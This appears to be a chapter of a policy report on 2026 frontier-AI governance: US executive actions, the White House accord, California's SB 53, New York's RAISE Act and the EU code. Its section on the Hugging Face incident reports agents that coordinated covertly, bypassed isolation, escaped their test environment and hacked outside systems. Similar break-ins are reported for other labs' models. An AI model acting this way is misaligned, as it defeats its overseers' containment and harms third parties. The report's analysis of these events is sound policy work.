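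Anthropic reported in its survey answers that it had carried out most of its framework, and the institute lists Meta's as substantially implemented too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs. The institute can't verify these statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It found that almost no company allowed a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Independent audits would be the obvious remedy, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors.

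## What do the 2026 agreements on frontier AI require, and what stands behind them?

In the summer of 2026, the US government invited AI developers to show it their models, and then forced one developer to withdraw two models. At the end of that summer, the six companies promised to hire auditors. No court can enforce either the invitation or the promise. But the government has other powers over these companies, and by September all six had seen it use one to force the withdrawal.

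### An invitation from the president

President Trump issued the invitation on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to prepare two things, one of which was a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

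The other was a voluntary framework, which officials would design with the developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, not the public release. If Calder, the imaginary developer, planned to give its new model to a group of banks on 31 March, officials could start examining it on 1 March, and the public might not get it until later.

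Trump ruled out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence to develop or release models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that he couldn't lawfully have created one anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and the courts would quickly have stopped him. On paper, a developer that declined the invitation would lose nothing.

### Anthropic loses two models for 19 days

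Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These rules restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The department's directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 or its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

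Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls and told developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. A company without one can obey an order like this only by cutting off every user.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said that other companies' public models could find them too. It added that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no frontier developer could release anything new. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company had a lot of money at stake in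 the dispute. Anthropic still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acted under a statute and through a transparent and fair process.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

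OpenAI had meanwhile been preparing to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration, and notes that OpenAI didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

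OpenAI therefore gave up something it wanted, for almost two weeks, because the government asked. This is clearer evidence of constraint than anything the 2024 elections accord produced. But the request came from a government that had taken a competitor's products off the market two weeks earlier, and the framework promised in the June order didn't yet exist, so the episode doesn't show that a voluntary code works.

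### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step amounted to a licensing regime. But it argues that every developer had reason to treat a request as an order once the government had withdrawn one company's models and decided when another could launch. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as establishing a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", despite its wording.

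The licensing label fits OpenAI's case fairly well, since the company waited for permission. It fits Anthropic's less well, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a licence and had to withdraw it afterwards, which is closer to a product recall. A licensing system also has rules for how to get a licence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* instead describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, which seems a more accurate description of what happened in June.

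The lack of rules also weakens the threat as a reason to cooperate. Suppose Calder thinks that if it keeps its model to itself, there is a 20 per cent chance of a ban that would cost $300 million, which is an expected loss of $60 million. If showing officials the model cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $15 million, and Calder has a good reason to accept the invitation. But if the chance stays at 20 per cent whatever Calder does, the threat gives it no reason to cooperate.

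Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperation may not protect a developer much. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. The government still issued the directive. But a formal review might let officials raise a problem before launch, when the developer can still fix it quietly. That would help both sides, and it is probably the best reason for a developer to take part.

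### The framework that nobody outside may read

According to the White House, officials finished the framework on 1 August. Three days later they met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others to discuss it, and the companies at the meeting accepted it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish the framework.

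Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are both state of the art and a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said that the framework defines neither "state of the art" nor "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review and want models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions.

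One reported provision is stricter than most developers' own rules. During the review, the model must stay in a secure environment that logs all access, and employees can make only limited use of it. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would limit the kind of early internal use that reviewers criticised OpenAI for.

Smaller developers and developers of open models, which anyone can download, complain that a few large companies helped settle rules that affect the whole market. They fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", a status open models may be unable to get. Some observers instead see an advantage for these developers, because companies outside the framework face fewer obstacles. Leaving out open models also leaves out Chinese ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among the models that worry Washington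 most.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. OpenAI supported the idea of a framework, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had hoped for "defined criteria, timelines, and a process". If the framework contains them, developers that weren't part of the talks can't use them to plan a release.

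The Center for American Progress warns, for example, that the administration could decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee isn't, so that only one party gets the latest models before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the excluded party might never find out, because the list of trusted partners is also secret.

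There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker might learn from them what to try. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so developers know whether they face a review. That would protect the tests just as well, so the need to protect them doesn't explain why the administration has withheld the whole document.

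Several senators wrote to ask for details of the framework. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for information about it, including the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Until it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has complied.

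### The Hugging Face incident

Shortly before the August meeting, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to early May, when AI agents struggling with security exercises began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the repository to share partial attacks and divide up the work. The model had also bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

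Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic eventually reported four cases. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had misconfigured the test, giving the model internet access.

### One accord with two names

On 29 September, Trump had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies and published a short agreement on his social network, Truth Social, under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, and on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. Duball calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but gives the same date, signatories and four points, so the two names almost certainly refer to one document.

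The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI.

The idea reportedly came from one of the signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. According to accounts by Semafor and Politico, summarised in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), he discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. He then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

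Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the later deadlines did not apply to them.

### The four commitments

The fullest published summary of the text, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

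1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
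4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everybody in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord never requires a company to withhold a model. It contains no thresholds, so a company could find a serious danger, report it to the right committee, start work on a fix and release the model in the meantime without breaking any of the four promises.

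In this respect the accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care, which set no limits on pollution. The accord also leaves a great deal to each signatory, stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

The leading companies already had controls on hacking, as Deutscher notes, but the Hugging Face incident showed that these controls could fail. The commitment on external auditors is the most likely to change anything, because few developers had allowed independent reviews before.

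### The deadlines

The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the deadlines on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).

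The last item is weaker because a company could miss the deadline and still truthfully say it had aimed to meet it. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check, and its board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day those standards are due. Unless the company works well ahead of schedule, the committee will have little to review in January beyond the company's own plans, and it is unlikely to have a finished audit.

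The agreements set no deadline for completing audits, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still be waiting for the first report a year later without having missed a deadline. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no date by which the controls must be fully working, and that the White House has not defined the "critical areas" they are to monitor.

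Even so, the dates make the promises easier to check. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that can't answer will have missed a clear deadline. Critics could never show such a clear failure for most of the promises in the 2024 elections accord.

### Who is independent, and who sees the findings?

An audit is useful to outsiders only if the auditor is free to criticize the company and someone outside the company learns the result. The accord is weak on both points. Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it and can replace it next time. An auditor that hopes to keep the work therefore has a reason to be lenient. It may do this without being dishonest, simply by giving the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI testing.

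Companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting standards that their clients didn't write, and for a listed company they sign an opinion that investors can read. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards. If Calder's standard required a monthly review of its models' activity logs, the auditor could truthfully report that Calder does this, and the board committee could be satisfied, even if a model broke out on the second day of the month and nobody checked the logs for another four weeks.

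A common standard from outside would help with this. Deutscher mentions one that the start-up AIUC released in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American businesses. Those businesses are potential customers and have a reason to want strict audits, while the AI companies have a reason to want audits they can pass. Firms that write audit standards or perform audits also benefit when audits become normal, so their advice to do more auditing deserves the same caution as developers' advice to do less of it.

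The accord allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", and the choice between them also matters. A group that tests models for dangerous abilities may know little about whether a company's internal procedures work, while an accounting firm may be good at assessing procedures but unable to tell whether a model is hiding something.

The findings go to the board committee. The published accounts of the accord include no requirement that the company give them to the government or the public. The framework agreed in August has almost the opposite arrangement.

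| | August 2026 access framework | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the text? | No | Yes |
| Who examines? | Government officials | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
| What do they examine? | The model | The company's controls |
| Who learns the result? | The government | A committee of the company's board |
| Could it delay a release? | Yes, by up to 30 days | Only if the company chooses |

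The public knows what the companies promised in September but has no right to learn whether they kept those promises. Officials can learn a good deal about a model under the framework, but the public can't find out what the officials were looking for.

The board committee could still be valuable. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident. If the safety team and the auditor report directly to the board, executives will find it harder to ignore such a warning. The committee's value depends largely on who sits on it. A director may have no job at the company and no business dealings with it, yet owe the seat to a founder who controls most of the votes. The published summaries of the accord don't define "independent" for directors or auditors.

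The government will hear from the companies mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Faisal. This may save everybody time, but officials will often get the industry's collective view of its progress and may learn less about which company is falling behind.

### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. He also called it an agreement that the whole industry could come to, which is a serious argument. Audits and safety teams cost money and may slow a company down, but they put it at less of a disadvantage if its main competitors have them too. The signatories include most of the leading American developers, though not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company.

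Supporters can also point out that the alternative is federal legislation on AI safety, which Trump opposes, and that Congress is at an impasse. Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. The accord, by contrast, was signed about a week after the idea came up at a dinner, and it set deadlines about nine weeks later. The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happens, the companies will already have some experience with them.

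Critics think the accord leaves the main problem untouched. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other and the public bears the consequences. In his view, only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the danger. Even if an auditor tells a board that its controls are poor, the board will still be under pressure from a competitor that is about to release a better model.

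The two sides disagree more about what would have happened without the accord than about its text. A stronger law seems unlikely for now even without the accord, but a serious accident or a different Congress could change that.

### What happens to a company that fails?

The accord itself sets no penalty, but the June export controls showed that the government can badly hurt an AI developer if it chooses, and the signatories presumably remember that. In principle, this gives the accord a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as the nuclear industry's INPO has.

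INPO could report a bad plant to the nuclear commission, but nothing obliges a company to give an AI auditor's report to the Commerce Department, so officials may never learn that a company has failed. The nuclear commission's job was to make plants safe, whereas safety is only one of the Trump administration's several aims for AI companies.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a warning about the second difference. After the company refused to drop its limits on military use, the administration went to court to defend its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Allen and the Center for American Progress both regard this as retaliation. The administration says its actions are about national security, and a government is entitled to choose its suppliers. But from the company's point of view, it suffered serious harm for keeping a limit it had set itself, whereas no one has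 yet suffered such harm for breaking a safety promise. A developer that draws the obvious lesson will try to stay on good terms with the administration, which may or may not require it to keep its promises.

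## How have lawmakers turned voluntary commitments into law?

An AI developer that wants to stay on good terms with a government has to guess which of its promises officials care about. A statute can remove this guesswork by stating the duty, the enforcer and the penalty. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to adopt safety frameworks, which companies first published voluntarily. The laws don't include everything the companies had promised, and California's omits the most demanding part.

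### California's SB 53

California's first attempt failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced a narrower bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

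The new law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but most of the burden falls on "large" frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have five main duties.

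1. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for catastrophic risks.
2. They must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with a summary of the risk assessments.
3. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.
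4. They must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.
5. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they follow their framework. The law exempts reasonable statements in good faith.

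A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the safety report weeks later, arguing that the release was "experimental". SB 53 leaves less room for that argument because it requires a report on each model once the developer makes it available for others to use. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to stretch that exemption to cover a public preview.

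SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

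Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, hiding an incident or failing to publish a required document. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers.

The legislature explained in the law that it acted because, although the main developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Voluntary practice made the law easier to pass because a dozen companies already had frameworks, so nobody could claim they were impossible. The legislature's explanation also suggests that the law demanded little new from the leading companies and more from those that had published less.

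Industry lobbying weakened California's AI safety bill before it passed, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An analysis for the California Legislature lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal use out of public view. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

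### One promise, clause by clause

The central duty in SB 53 closely resembles the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish frameworks and act on them. The table compares that promise with the statute.

| Seoul commitments | SB 53 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the next summit | Publish one on the company's website and review it at least once a year | The duty continues indefinitely |
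| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The company need not decide which risks are intolerable |
| Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold | Describe how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments | Little |
| Don't develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it extensively internally | The promise to stop is missing |
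| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do | Describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Little |
| Keep these commitments | Comply with the framework | The attorney general can sue |

California made companies' voluntary promise to publish their safety frameworks legally binding, but it didn't require them to hold back models that are too risky. A company may still write in its framework that it won't release a model above a certain level of risk. The state could then enforce that rule, which gives companies a reason to leave it out.

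### OpenAI and its two frameworks

The duty to follow a framework became controversial within about six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the campaign group that had tracked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model had crossed OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such models doing things like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the Midas Project believed OpenAI had not put them in place.

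OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Judges often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't tell them to treat frameworks this way. If they don't, a company may benefit from unclear wording in its framework.

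In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators. It commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, OpenAI says it will place the model in one of three risk tiers, which determine the safeguards.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no risk tiers in the published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and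 said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a developer's report on a new model to summarise the assessments made under its framework and their results, so leaving the tiers out would also be a problem. And if OpenAI really uses the older framework, the document it wrote for the law isn't the one that guides its decisions. The September allegation is unproven, but it is easier to test than the February one because anyone can check whether the tiers were published.

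If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as they followed those rules.

The Hugging Face incident showed that SB 53's reporting threshold is another weakness. OpenAI's agent took more than 17,000 hostile actions during the intrusion, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent the company. OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and gone to the FBI. Yet California concluded that the hack didn't meet the threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

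The threshold for a critical safety incident is very high. Most kinds require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and the hack killed nobody. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The late amendments narrowed the definition towards incidents that cause actual harm, so they may have excluded near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger.

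In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack had probably made opposition harder to defend. After an expensive accident, a company may also prefer a rule that makes its rivals take the same precautions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company over what he called deceptive safety claims and dangerous models (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). He called OpenAI a public nuisance in the suit, using a legal idea much older than SB 53. No company is publicly known to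 have paid a penalty under SB 53.

### New York moves closer to California

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

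Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold instead of one based on training costs. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Polk explains that the law, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The final version appears to drop the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

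The New York and California laws still differ in some ways. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could make the duties more precise without a new statute, or soften them if the companies lobby it successfully. Hochul's office also announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

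The wish for a single rule clearly influenced New York. A joint standard saves companies from preparing two different frameworks, and it is harder for opponents to dismiss as the whim of one state. But New York matched California mainly by weakening its own requirements, and with identical duties, the two laws share any weakness in those duties.

### The European route

In California, the voluntary frameworks came before the law. The EU instead passed its AI Act in 2024 and then asked experts to write a code, with contributions from companies and others, showing companies how to obey it. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025,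 but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

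The code requires more of companies than SB 53 does when a model is dangerous. Signatories must have a safety framework, and they may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This preserves much of the Seoul promise to stop, although the company makes the first judgement. Signatories must also assign people to oversee risks, take responsibility for them, monitor them and check the work, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power (European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)).

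The voluntary European code names the same four dangers as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so OpenAI seems to have written the framework with both the EU and California in mind. As a result, California may be able to enforce a category from the European code.

Refusing to sign the code is not itself an offence, but it leaves a company less certain about how to show that it complies with the law. Signatories know what evidence the Commission expects, while Meta, which did not sign, has to decide for itself what evidence to provide and may face more questions. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

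Even a company that refuses to sign the code can't fully escape it. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests showed the Office expected providers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. On his account, the code is becoming the standard for all providers. His firm represents such providers, so he knows the process from the companies' side.

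The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum therefore exceeds €15 million for companies with turnover above €500 million.

A penalty would have to be large to change the decision of Calder, the imaginary developer. Calder skipped its tests because the $200 million gain exceeded its expected loss of $120 million, a 0.3 chance of losing $400 million. A $1 million Californian penalty would raise that expected loss by only $300,000. If Calder has a turnover of $10 billion, an EU fine could reach $300 million. A fine that large would raise the expected loss to $210 million, a 0.3 chance of losing $700 million, so Calder would run the tests.

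That calculation unrealistically assumes that discovery always brings the maximum fine. SB 53 could also change Calder's mind by making discovery more likely, through its public reports and protection for whistleblowers. If these raised the probability of discovery to 0.5, the expected loss with the small Californian penalty would be $200.5 million, just enough to make Calder run the tests. The Californian law therefore depends much more on exposure than on fines.

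The Commission has used its mildest powers so far. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports that civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

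That capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

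Lawmakers have also amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so the amendment does not help companies that hoped to wait out the Act's duties on frontier models.

### Rules about procedure and rules about content

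SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly regulate procedure. They require a developer to write down how it deals with dangers, do what it wrote and report on the result. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act tried to limit the danger itself by banning unreasonable risk.

Lawmakers have good reasons to start with procedural rules. There is no agreed test of whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and a law that makes companies explain their methods gives the state some of the knowledge it would need to write a good substantive rule later.

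But a company that is legally required to follow its own framework can still rewrite it. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change, and the justification doesn't have to convince anyone.

Suppose Calder's framework promises six weeks of tests. On 1 March the company cuts this to two weeks, and the next day it releases a model tested for only that long. It publishes the new framework on 30 March, with a paragraph about efficiency. Customers who read the old version on the website in the meantime would have had a false impression of the tests. Bonta could argue that Calder had to follow the old version until it published the new one, or that leaving the old one up was misleading. No court has settled the question. Neither argument would work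 if Calder published the new framework and the paragraph about efficiency on 1 March.

The law does make such changes visible. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it publicly explained why, and critics could compare the old and new versions. SB 53 requires every large developer to do at least that much. A company that cares about its reputation may keep a commitment to avoid the embarrassment of dropping it publicly. As with the voluntary frameworks, though, embarrassment is a weak restraint if competitors are making the same change.

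The duty also rewards developers for promising less, since a developer that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" can hardly break its framework. Platforms withdrew promises when they faced legal force behind the EU disinformation code. AI developers can't withdraw entirely, because SB 53 requires every framework to cover ten subjects, from thresholds to the security of unreleased models. But the law doesn't set how strict a developer's commitments must be on any of them.

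SB 53 is stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care because California can punish a breach. But it has the same basic problem, because a company can comply fully by following a poor procedure.

The European arrangement lies somewhere in between. The code describes procedures, but the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the AI Act, so a company can't remove it by editing its framework. The Commission can decide that a company's safeguards are inadequate even if the company followed its framework. This gives officials more discretion, and companies less certainty, than a checklist would. The result also depends heavily on whether 36 people can judge models that the developers themselves struggle to understand.

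As a modest reform, California could require a company that weakens its framework to publish the new version some time before it takes effect, and to keep applying the old version to any model already in testing. The company could still revise its framework as it learned from experience, but it couldn't lower the standard just as a model was about to fail it.

### One rule for the whole country?

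The state laws may not last. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The federal government has considered overriding such laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

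Congress could override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

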